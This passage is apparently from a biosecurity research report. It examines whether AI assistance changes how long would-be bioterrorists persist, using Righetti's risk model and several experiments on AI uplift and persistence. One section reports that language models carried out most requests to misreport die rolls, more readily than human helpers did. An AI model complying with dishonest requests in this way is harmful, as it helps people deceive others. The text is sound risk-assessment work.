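Righetti gives all three groups the same perseverance rate. The survey partly supports this, since respondents expected only small differences between experts and novices. But Righetti concedes that biology PhDs may be willing to make more attempts because they expect to succeed. The willingness formula also predicts this, because a failed experiment lowers everyone's perceived chance of success, but a person who starts with a high estimate can see it drop further before giving up.

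The calculation of L has a similar weakness within each group. It multiplies the share of people who last a given time by the average success rate for that time, which assumes that people who last are no more able than people who quit. If those who stay for a year were twice as able as the average graduate, the overall success rate would be 1.5% instead of 1%. Righetti does allow for this kind of link elsewhere, raising his estimates for the stages after the laboratory work when reviewers pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory are probably also better at everything else.

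Persistence may also depend on how the work is going, since people often quit because they keep failing and continue because something has worked. If so, an AI that prevented failures would also increase persistence. If it halved the time required, and the faster progress made people willing to work twice as long, the success rate in the illustration would rise from 1% to nearly 4%. A model that treats ability and persistence as independent leaves out this effect.

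### How many people would start

The radicalization rate is badly named, because it measures more than extreme beliefs. Righetti defines it as the chance that a person will put in at least one month of serious, sustained effort in a given year. Someone who hates humanity but gives up after a weekend doesn't count. The rate therefore includes the first month of persistence, and the perseverance rate covers only the effort after that. If an AI kept a discouraged person working for five weeks instead of three, that person would count as radicalized even though their beliefs hadn't changed.

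A project that is quicker and more likely to succeed should attract more people. Righetti compares someone who expects to work for a year with a 1% chance of success and someone who expects to work for three months with a 20% chance. In the willingness formula, suppose both value success at 1,000 and each month of work at −10. If we ignore the risk of arrest, W is 10 − 120 = −110 for the first person and 200 − 30 = 170 for the second, so only the second would start.

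In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the radicalization rate for science graduates and for his "others" group. He explains in a footnote that more people might be willing to try if they knew AI had greatly increased their chance of success. Raising the rate is sensible, but his reason is incomplete. It depends on what people believe about AI, which may not match what AI can do. It also leaves out the time saved, which his own comparison includes. And he doesn't apply it to biology PhDs, whose radicalization rate stays the same even though their success rate doubles.

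He also does not derive the size of the increase. Across his groups, the rate of attempts rises steeply with ability. Biology PhDs are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. If AI makes graduates 11 times as likely to succeed, a doubling in attempts could be much too low. But PhDs may try more often because they think about viruses all day, and AI would not make other people do that. One reviewer did not raise the rate because doing so seemed "too speculative", while another expected attempts to increase in every group, perhaps most among science graduates.

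This assumption has a large effect on the result. With Righetti's central estimates, the annual risk without AI is 0.16%. Raising only the laboratory success rates increases it to 0.69%. Doubling the two radicalization rates as well, as the footnote assumes, increases it to 1.14%, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of the total increase. Without the gain in laboratory success, the same doubling would have raised the risk to only 0.20%. Righetti stresses this interaction: willingness matters more when people are more capable. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their radicalization rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

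His starting rates are also the weakest numbers in the model. He estimated them from past attempts to obtain biological agents, other rare crimes, the number of people with apocalyptic or misanthropic beliefs, and the survey, in which some answers were so high that he suspected a misunderstanding. He has good reason to go above the public record, because some experts told him that ricin attempts in the United States were more than 30 times as common as the official count. But at least one of his comparisons appears to contain an arithmetical error. In the main text, he gives the rate of plots to assassinate American presidents as 32 per 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year). In the appendix, he counts 32 plots over the whole period since the Second World War, in an adult population of about 175 million, which is one plot per 400 million person-years.

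The appendix also ends with a best guess that one person in a billion would seriously attempt such an attack in a given year. The model uses one in 33 million for science graduates, about 30 times higher, and one in 100 million for the "others" group. Righetti may have raised the figures deliberately after seeing the survey, but he doesn't explain the gap. The gap affects the AI scenario more than the baseline because these two groups account for almost four-fifths of the risk with AI, while biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of it without AI.

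## Experiments on AI and the willingness to keep working

Righetti could not determine from his sources whether AI changes persistence. Psychologists and economists have studied a similar question with ordinary people doing harmless tasks. These tasks are short and low-stakes, so the results are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size over months.

### Fractions and a skip button

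The most direct evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 paid online participants in the United States.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The group then had to do the last three problems without the chatbot. They knew they would lose access to it for some problems, but not when. The control group worked without it throughout.

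Everyone also had a skip button. Pay did not depend on the score and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a deliberate decision not to engage, independent of ability. This interpretation is only partly right, because someone who doesn't know how to divide fractions may see little point in guessing.

People with the chatbot solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group while it was available, but solved fewer and skipped more after it was removed. The table shows the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

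| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control | Solved, after AI | Solved, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

In the first experiment, skip rates varied so widely between people that most of the skipping must have come from those who skipped all or nearly all of the last three problems. The overall skip rate is therefore close to the share of people who gave up altogether.

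But that experiment also has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the chatbot could meet this requirement by copying its answers, but people without it had to be able to do fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group. The people left in the control group were therefore probably better at fractions than those left in the AI group. The two groups would have had the same skip rate if the excluded people had skipped about half of the last three problems, and people who could solve almost nothing might easily have skipped that many.

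The second experiment fixed this by giving people three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and excluding those who got none right. Exclusion rates were nearly equal, at 12% with AI and 13% without. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples, which the researchers took away before the last three problems so that both groups lost something. The difference in skipping rates shrank from nine percentage points to three, which could easily be chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was two points. The better of the two fraction experiments is therefore weak evidence that losing an AI makes people give up, although it confirms that they do worse.

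The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants answered five questions with or without the chatbot and then three without it. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because that is too little time to read the passage. One group skipped roughly 20 questions and the other two or three. The difference was significant, and remained so without the two lowest scorers in the AI group, but these numbers are small.

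### Less persistence or less practice?

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the last three problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, and those who hadn't used the chatbot skipped 7%, the same as the control group. All four groups had performed about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

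This fits the idea that taking answers reduces persistence, but people chose how to use the chatbot. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would probably ask for answers and also skip problems later. The easy problems at the start might not have revealed this difference between people, because hardly anyone skips an easy problem. To settle the matter, researchers would have to assign some people a chatbot that gives only hints.

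Alternatively, the control group may have skipped fewer of the last three problems because practice had made them easier. By then, the control group had spent ten minutes doing fractions, while many people in the AI group had spent that time copying answers. In that case, AI prevented people from acquiring a skill rather than reducing their persistence. This objection applies less to the reading experiment, since five practice questions are unlikely to make an adult a much better reader.

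Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to be solved that quickly, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. In the willingness formula, the first effect would raise E, the perceived effort, and the second would lower p, the perceived chance of success. The experiments did not measure either belief.

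### Boredom after working with AI

Other researchers have asked people directly how they feel when they go back to working without AI. Fortune (2025) reported on four experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which 3,500 participants did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, reportedly fell by 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%.

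These are self-reported feelings, and bored people don't always quit. The operators of attack-for-hire websites put up with boring work for months while it paid. Still, Wu's results make it more plausible that some of the skipping in Liu's experiments reflected a loss of interest and not just a lack of practice.

The availability of AI may weaken people's motivation even if they don't use it. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), an interview study of programming students, found that many still wanted to learn but had a harder time justifying the effort when a faster alternative was always available. Some felt that their work had lost value because classmates could get similar results with less effort. The students had volunteered to talk about motivation, so they may have cared about it more than most students do.

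*Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, by contrast, cites several reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to their intrinsic motivation. These results don't necessarily contradict Wu's, because a student can enjoy learning with an AI and still find the next task dull without it.

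### People who did no worse afterwards

People do not always do worse after losing an AI, either. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without a chatbot. Participants had to read a report, work out what was going wrong and write a reply to their boss. They then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse on these questions than those who had not, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

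Two differences from Liu's experiments could explain this. Cruces and colleagues paid people according to their performance, up to about $18, so participants had a reason to keep trying. The final questions in their experiment were also about the problem people had just worked on, so someone who had read the chatbot's diagnosis of a failing cafeteria could repeat it. Liu's participants had to solve new fraction problems, where an answer copied from an earlier one didn't help.

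How people used the chatbot mattered here too. Among those who relied on it heavily, those who spent longer than average on the task did much better on the final questions than those who spent less. Fan describes a similar pattern in a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which AI access raised scores on a later test without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the AI to write text lost their gains when they worked alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill.

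None of these results directly contradicts Liu's finding on skipping, because they measure how well people performed, not whether they gave up. No independent team appears to have repeated the skip-button experiment, so the reading result rests on one small study and the fraction result on two, the better of which was inconclusive.

### Persistence while the AI is still there

Liu's participants skipped fewer problems while they had the chatbot, though copying an answer takes very little persistence. Their ability to work without it may have been falling at the same time. AI could therefore make people more likely to finish a project while they still have access to it, even if it also makes them less able to finish one alone.

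Access to AI doesn't always keep people going, though. In the Argentine experiment, 64% of people with AI completed the session, compared with 66% of those without. The AI group also had a short tutorial, which may have led a few participants to quit, but there is no sign that the chatbot made people more likely to finish.

What the AI tells people to do next may matter more. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. The odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students told what to change as for those only prompted to reflect. The students still had to make the revisions themselves, but specific instructions seem to have made the next step easier to take. An AI that gives a discouraged person a clear next step might keep them working even without praise.

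### Work that nobody would have started

AI can also lead people to start tasks. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with the company's model, Claude, would not have been done otherwise. Examples included documentation, testing and small tools that were useful but not worth building by hand. On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

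Some of their comments describe the effort barrier almost exactly. One said Claude greatly reduced the energy needed to start on a problem, so they were willing to take on many more. Another said it helped them "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately". A third used Claude less when excited about a task and more when resistant to it. Delegating the dull parts may also matter for enjoyment, since *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people can become less satisfied when AI leaves them with a passive role in early creative work.

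The 27% is a rough figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands, starting with 0–20%. If Anthropic used the middle of each band, an engineer who thought the true figure was zero would have counted as 10%. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. The figure doesn't isolate effort either, because some of the new work was outside people's expertise, and an engineer who had never built a user interface may have lacked the skill to do it rather than the patience.

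A field experiment avoids most of these problems. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied 11 teaching assistants on a university machine learning course, where writing feedback on students' answers was optional. For a random selection of answers, an AI system showed them a draft comment after they had finished grading. They could edit or ignore it. The drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points.

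The assistants took about as long to write a comment with a draft as without one, and because they wrote more comments with drafts, they spent more time on feedback overall. They said in interviews that the drafts helped them begin. The willingness formula adds up all the remaining effort, so it doesn't capture this well. Some people seem to avoid a task because the first minute is unpleasant, and an AI that gets them through that minute can lead them to do more work in total.

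The assistants also wrote less feedback as the semester went on, whether or not they had drafts, although the drafts continued to make a difference. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that getting people to start is different from getting them to continue. Anyone whose project takes hundreds of hours will have to start and then keep going.

People may also start a project because they expect AI to save more effort than it does. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so that slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how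 much effort AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. People decide whether to start based on the effort they expect, so even an AI that saves no time could increase the number of attempts.

### Cheating through a machine

People did innocent work in all of these experiments. AI could also weaken moral reluctance by letting a machine carry out the objectionable step. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by giving people a small temptation to cheat.

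Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could gain by reporting higher numbers. The honest total was 35 cents and the maximum was 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple computer program do it. In the first study, which had 597 participants, the share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave the program its instructions:

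- about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves;
- about 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll;
- about 50% were honest when they chose example data for the program to learn from;
- about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. Saved effort can't explain the cheating, because turning the dial to accuracy is as easy as turning it to profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people cheat without spelling out what they are asking for. The 15% probably overstates the effect, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the result also held when the researchers compared the reported totals.

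The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether they go to a machine or a person. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they did not ask machines for significantly more of it than they asked of other people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 83% of the income and human helpers 85%.

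Human helpers carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance, but general reminders about honesty often had little effect. Those models are now old, and misreporting a die roll is very different from helping to kill someone, which current models have much stronger safeguards against. But a person who needs help with many small dishonest steps, such as writing a misleading letter, may get it more readily from a language model than from an acquaintance.

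These experiments are weak evidence about violence. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice, and their lies had no identifiable victim. Someone who tells a program to maximise profit can pretend not to know how it will do so, but a person planning a massacre knows what the result will be. Most participants in the later studies also said they would rather do the task themselves in future, so people don't always want to distance themselves from an act by delegating it.

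### When access is refused or cut off

AI companies can refuse a request at the start or block an account once a project is under way. No experiment has tested how either affects someone with a harmful goal, but the willingness formula shows why the timing could matter.

The invented person from earlier had an expected gain of 30, effort of 25 and risk of 10, and started only because an AI halved the effort. If the company had refused to help at the outset, W would have stayed at −5 and the person would not have started.

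If the company blocks them halfway through, finishing alone takes 12.5 units of effort, and W is 30 − 12.5 − 10 = 7.5. They therefore continue, although they would never have begun without the AI. In this example, a block makes them stop only if it comes during the first fifth of the work. Help that a company later withdraws can thus leave more people working on a project than if the AI had never existed.

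Liu's and Wu's results suggest the later block might work better than this. If the remaining work felt 50% harder after months of assistance, and the person's estimated chance of success fell to 25%, W would be −3.75 and they would quit. They might also be less able to finish, because they had skipped the practice. They would also learn from the block that someone has noticed, which raises the perceived risk.

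Relying on this would be unwise, because Liu's participants lost the chatbot after about ten minutes and nobody has shown that the effect lasts even until the next day. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release and found that students spent less time on maths problems. But these students presumably still had AI, so their behaviour is not evidence of what people do when they lose it.

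The participants also had almost no reason to care about the result. They received the same pay whether they solved a fraction problem or skipped it, so feeling that the work was slightly harder could be enough to make them stop. That feeling would matter much less to a committed attacker.

Finally, the researchers took away the only AI participants could use, but a person whose account is blocked can open another one, switch to a competitor or download a model. If they have grown used to assistance, they may be more likely to look for a replacement than to give up. The final study in *The efficiency-gain illusion* measured whether people chose AI immediately after using it, and the paper's discussion suggests that they may keep using it partly out of inertia. If so, the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues describe would protect the public only where a replacement was hard to find.

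## What laboratory trials with novices show about effort and giving up

The skip-button experiments lasted minutes. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a much longer trial at Active Site, a research non-profit. It offered 153 novices 156 hours each in a laboratory, about a month of full-time work. The main result, published in February 2026, was that AI made no detectable difference to how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

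With so few successes, chance could easily have hidden a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.6.

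People who fail still do a great deal of work, though, and the trial recorded much of it.

### Getting started and getting further

Some people never begin a task because they can't work out how to approach it or which materials they need. Hong and colleagues divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps, from a participant's report of starting to the finished product. A larger share of the AI group began the tasks, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step in assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.

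The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, and the same people worked on all the tasks. If a few more people in the AI group happened to start a task, and both groups then progressed equally well, the AI group would be ahead at every later step too. Participants also had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the AI group's lead at the start of virus production may come from its lead with the cells rather than from greater willingness to start.

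Hong and colleagues handled the overlap between steps by counting only the furthest step each person reached on a task. They then used a model to estimate how much AI raised the odds of getting past any given step. The probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96% across the four tasks. The lowest figure leaves almost a one in five chance that AI had no effect or hindered people. The analysis was also exploratory, so it justifies looking for the same pattern in another trial but is only weak evidence that the pattern is real.

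In the model, AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step, so the model can't show whether AI helped people begin or helped them finish. Hong and colleagues also report how many people reached a milestone fairly late in each task, which allows a rough check. The table leaves out virus production because participants could meet the final criterion for that task without reaching its milestone.

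| Task | Reached the milestone, internet | Reached the milestone, AI | Of those, finished, internet | Of those, finished, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 49 of 76 | 58 of 77 | 42 (86%) | 53 (91%) |
| Assembling DNA | 18 of 76 | 22 of 77 | 14 (78%) | 12 (55%) |
| Measuring RNA | 7 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 5 (71%) | 8 (57%) |

Across these three tasks, the AI group reached a milestone 94 times and the internet group 74 times. After reaching one, the AI group finished 78% of the time and the internet group 82%. Any advantage from AI seems to have come before the milestone. But the numbers are small, and AI may have helped some less able people past steps that would otherwise have stopped them, which would lower the AI group's finishing rate.

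Bad advice may also help explain the poor results in assembling DNA. In the chat records, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. The AI therefore appears to have led people to start before they knew what they needed. Outside a trial, a wrong order costs money and perhaps attracts attention, so people who start this way might give up early.

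Hong and colleagues plot how many people completed each step as falling curves, and they call the losses attrition. The curves resemble the perseverance curve in Righetti's estimates, but they track steps completed instead of months worked. They can't show how many people gave up, because someone who kept trying a step without success looks the same as someone who never tried it again.

### Time and attempts

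On one task, growing cells, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days available. Part of the gap therefore comes from more people succeeding with AI (69%, against 55% without it). Among those who succeeded, the AI group finished three or four days sooner, by a rough calculation.

Participants who succeeded with AI also needed fewer attempts on two of the five tasks. For growing the cells, the median was three attempts with AI and four without. For the warm-up task of accurately measuring small volumes of liquid, it was five with AI and eight without. On the other three tasks, the median was two attempts in both groups.

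Fewer failures should mean fewer occasions to quit, so this is some evidence that AI could protect people from discouragement. But a median of eight attempts also means that at least half of the successful internet users failed seven or more times at a dull exercise and carried on, so they did not lack persistence. It would be more useful to know how many times the unsuccessful participants tried before they stopped. Hong and colleagues assessed every submitted sample, but they report the number of attempts only for people who succeeded.

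A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how much another attempt can matter. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days. The researchers then let everyone who had failed try again, and the totals rose to four and three. (In each group, one of these people had completed the steps, but a final test found none of the protein.)

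If the volunteers had all stopped after their first failure, AI would have appeared to triple the number of successes. After one more attempt each, the gap narrowed to one person. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the pattern is consistent with the calculation that working longer and working faster have the same effect on success.

### How hard the work felt

Hong and colleagues also asked participants to complete the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) every day for each task they had worked on. On this standard questionnaire, people rate how demanding a task was, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. In the first week, the average effort rating was 5.7 in both groups. By the eighth week, it was 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without. Over the same period, average frustration fell from 5.1 in both groups to 4.1 with AI and 4.5 without. The differences between the groups are small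 compared with the variation between people, whose ratings typically lay about two points from the average.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that AI makes laboratory work feel easier, because every session lasted four hours whatever the participants achieved. A participant who got through an easy step with the AI's help would spend the rest of the session on a harder one, and might finish just as tired. The questionnaire measures how hard an average day is, but an effort barrier depends on how many such days a project takes. If AI users got the same result after fewer attempts, they spent less effort in total even though each day felt about as hard.

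The ratings also come only from people who were still working on a task. If the most frustrated participants gave up, average frustration would fall without anyone feeling better. This may explain some of the decline in both groups. It could also hide a difference between the groups if AI kept frustrated people working who would otherwise have quit.

Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to think the AI was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Using AI therefore seems to have lowered people's expectations of it, while going without it seems to have raised them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The beliefs of people who haven't yet tried matter most for the decision to start a project, and those beliefs were too optimistic about what AI could do in the laboratory in 2025.

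AI changed the experience more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. In it, 57 novices were given difficult biology questions and programming problems, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours per task. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. (The paper's headline figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of those percentages.) Novices with AI rated the tasks as less difficult and were more confident in their answers at every stage.

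AI users also seemed more frustrated. An AI system that sorted participants' written comments found frustration more often in theirs, by an estimated 39 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI takes over tedious work but also produces long answers that are hard to digest. The Los Alamos volunteers likewise complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. An earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video had annoyed people in other ways, for example by telling them to press red buttons on machines that had none.

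However, the frustration may simply reflect how Zhang and colleagues collected comments. After each task, they invited AI users to describe moments when the AI had been "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating". They asked the other participants about roadblocks, without mentioning frustration. AI users also wrote longer comments, which left more room for complaints. The difficulty ratings are better evidence because both groups rated the same thing. Those ratings suggest that AI lowers the perceived effort of work on a computer.

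AI might have lowered the actual effort further if novices had relied on it more. On most of the tests, the best AI model working alone scored higher than novices working with AI. Four in five AI users asked a model for a direct answer at some point, but most also checked what it told them. A novice who gave the best model the question and used its answer would often have done better and needed almost no persistence.

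### Who gave up

In Hong's trial, access to AI had no visible effect on whether people kept coming, which is the trial's most direct measure of persistence. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Only 25 of the 153 left early or missed more than four sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the internet group. Two of the 13 withdrew within 48 hours without ever using the AI.

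More than nine in ten participants never completed the core tasks, yet most came back almost every weekday for eight weeks. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, estimated that half of the would-be attackers who had put in a month would quit by the end of the second month. The trial did not reproduce that rate of quitting and was not designed to.

Participants could give up on a task and still come to the laboratory. They chose which of the available tasks to work on, so someone tired of assembling DNA could work with the cells instead without losing anything. This was the only kind of quitting that the trial left people free to do, but the attrition curves don't distinguish it from failure. Hong and colleagues kept chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks, which might show when a person stopped trying. They also measured self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability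 to succeed, but didn't use it in the subgroup analyses they report.

In the Los Alamos trial, nobody gave up. Six volunteers failed the first time and all six tried again, but only after an expert had given them guidance. The researchers also offered help whenever a volunteer was stuck, because they wanted each person to complete as much of the procedure as possible. A lone actor who is stuck may well stop at that point, with no expert there to suggest a better question for the chatbot.

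The Los Alamos researchers argue that future trials should measure progress at many points and divide the work into segments, so that people who fail one segment can still attempt the next. They would record the number and type of mistakes in each segment and whether the person completed it. This is a good way to find out where novices lack skill, and it provides much more information about each participant than a single pass or fail. It is less suitable for studying persistence, because a fresh start after each failure spares people the consequences that would make them quit. The researchers also advise observers not to infer what participants are thinking or feeling. That keeps the data objective, but without some measure of feelings, such as a questionnaire, nobody can tell whether a participant is bored or confused.

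Of these trials, the one by Zhang and colleagues came closest to letting people quit. Participants submitted their best answer so far, with a confidence rating, every 30 minutes. They could stop before time ran out if they judged that they had made no real progress since their last submission. On most tests, scores kept rising during the session in the AI group but hardly changed in the group without AI. People without AI therefore had more reason to stop, and AI may have kept people working by making it clear that more time would improve their answers.

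The study can't confirm this. Zhang and colleagues chart how long people worked, but someone who stopped early might have been stuck or satisfied, and the stopping rule covers both. AI users may also have finished sooner because they had less left to do. Working time is hard to interpret as persistence without a record of why each person stopped.

| | Hong and colleagues | Los Alamos pilot | Zhang and colleagues |
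|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 | 57 |
| Type of work | Laboratory | Laboratory | Computer |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Two attempts of three days | 1.5 to 13 hours a task |
| Records of time and effort | Days to success, attempts, steps reached, daily NASA-TLX ratings | Pass or fail for each day, observers' notes | Answers and confidence every 30 minutes, working time, difficulty ratings, comments |
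| What kept people working | Hourly pay and a bonus | Expert help when stuck | Hourly pay |

### Paying people to persist

Like Hong's trial, Zhang's study paid participants by the hour, at $50 for programming tasks and $28 for the others. Paying them was fair, and few novices would otherwise spend two months of weekdays on a study. But the pay also gave participants much of their reason to persist, and a study of quitting would need to test whether they persist without it.

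Suppose an hour of laboratory work takes someone 5 units of effort and brings progress they value at 4 units. They quit. If an AI cuts the effort to 3 units, they continue. Now suppose a researcher pays them a wage worth 8 units an hour. They stay with or without the AI, so the trial shows no effect of AI on quitting, even though AI would have kept the same person from quitting without pay. Equal dropout in Hong's two groups is therefore very weak evidence that AI leaves persistence unchanged.

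Paying participants can also make AI's effect on success look smaller than it would be without pay. In Hong's trial, half of the AI group had grown cells successfully by about day 31 and half of the internet group by about day 45, though both figures are imprecise. If participants had been quitting at 20% a week, another invented rate, 37% would still have been working on day 31 but only 24% on day 45. Saving two weeks matters much more when people keep quitting. But if most unpaid novices quit in the first few days, hardly anyone in either group would succeed, and the AI would appear useless.

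Besides their pay, participants had an equipped laboratory and no reason to fear arrest, which made it easier to carry on. In the willingness formula, the risk was close to zero and the wage compensated for the effort. The trial also admitted only people who were available for all eight weeks, which would have excluded someone like Richard, the extremist with a job and five children at home.

In other respects a real attacker might persist more than these participants did. Most of them were students, and they had no great stake in the result. The rules also barred them from studying the tasks outside their sessions, so even a participant who became obsessed with the work could not spend extra time on it. Breivik worked on his project full-time for months, and a trial with fixed hours cannot identify people like him. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, and most would-be attackers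 might do far less work than that, though a few might do much more.

The Los Alamos researchers considered using pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, but worried that it would attract people who mainly wanted the money. Hourly pay also imitates that motivation poorly, because it rewards time spent, whereas an attacker gets nothing until the project works. Zhang and colleagues say that most participants on their written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for performance, and so had little reason to cheat. The hourly wage also gave them little reason to finish quickly, and stopping early could cost them money.

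The trials are still valid measures of skill, and steady attendance helps researchers test whether AI can teach novices to grow cells. But the results are harder to apply to people who would stop turning up. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of Hong's trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Given that result, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently expect much of the extra laboratory skill never to lead to an outbreak, although the smaller increase could also be because some outbreaks would come from accidents or from experts, whom a gain among novices would not affect.

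### Newer models

Newer models have surpassed all the AI systems used in these three studies. The Los Alamos volunteers used o1, and the other two studies mostly used models from the first half of 2025. The results therefore don't rule out a larger effect on novices' effort or success with current models.

Laboratory trials have trouble keeping up with new AI models. Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, that companies launched four frontier models while Hong's trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. Righetti wants such trials about twice a year, as a check on the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

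No later laboratory trial with novices appears to have reported results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relied on Hong's and Zhang's studies to compare AI's effect on physical and digital work. In most of the trials that companies have published since then, participants write plans. For its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better protocols with AI than with the internet alone, but they were not novices and did no laboratory work.

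The AI developer Reflection also used a written exercise. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a laboratory project with either the company's Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3. Fewer people scored above zero with Beam. Because the trial compared two AI models, it can't show how much either one helps beyond what the internet already offers. A score of zero could also mean either that the person worked hard and got everything wrong or that they lost interest early on. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but these are at an early stage.

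One planning trial tried to supply a motive. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to spend one or two days planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Each participant played a character with a life history, a path to radicalisation and reasons for wanting to attack. The researchers could confirm a material improvement from AI only for the radiological plans.

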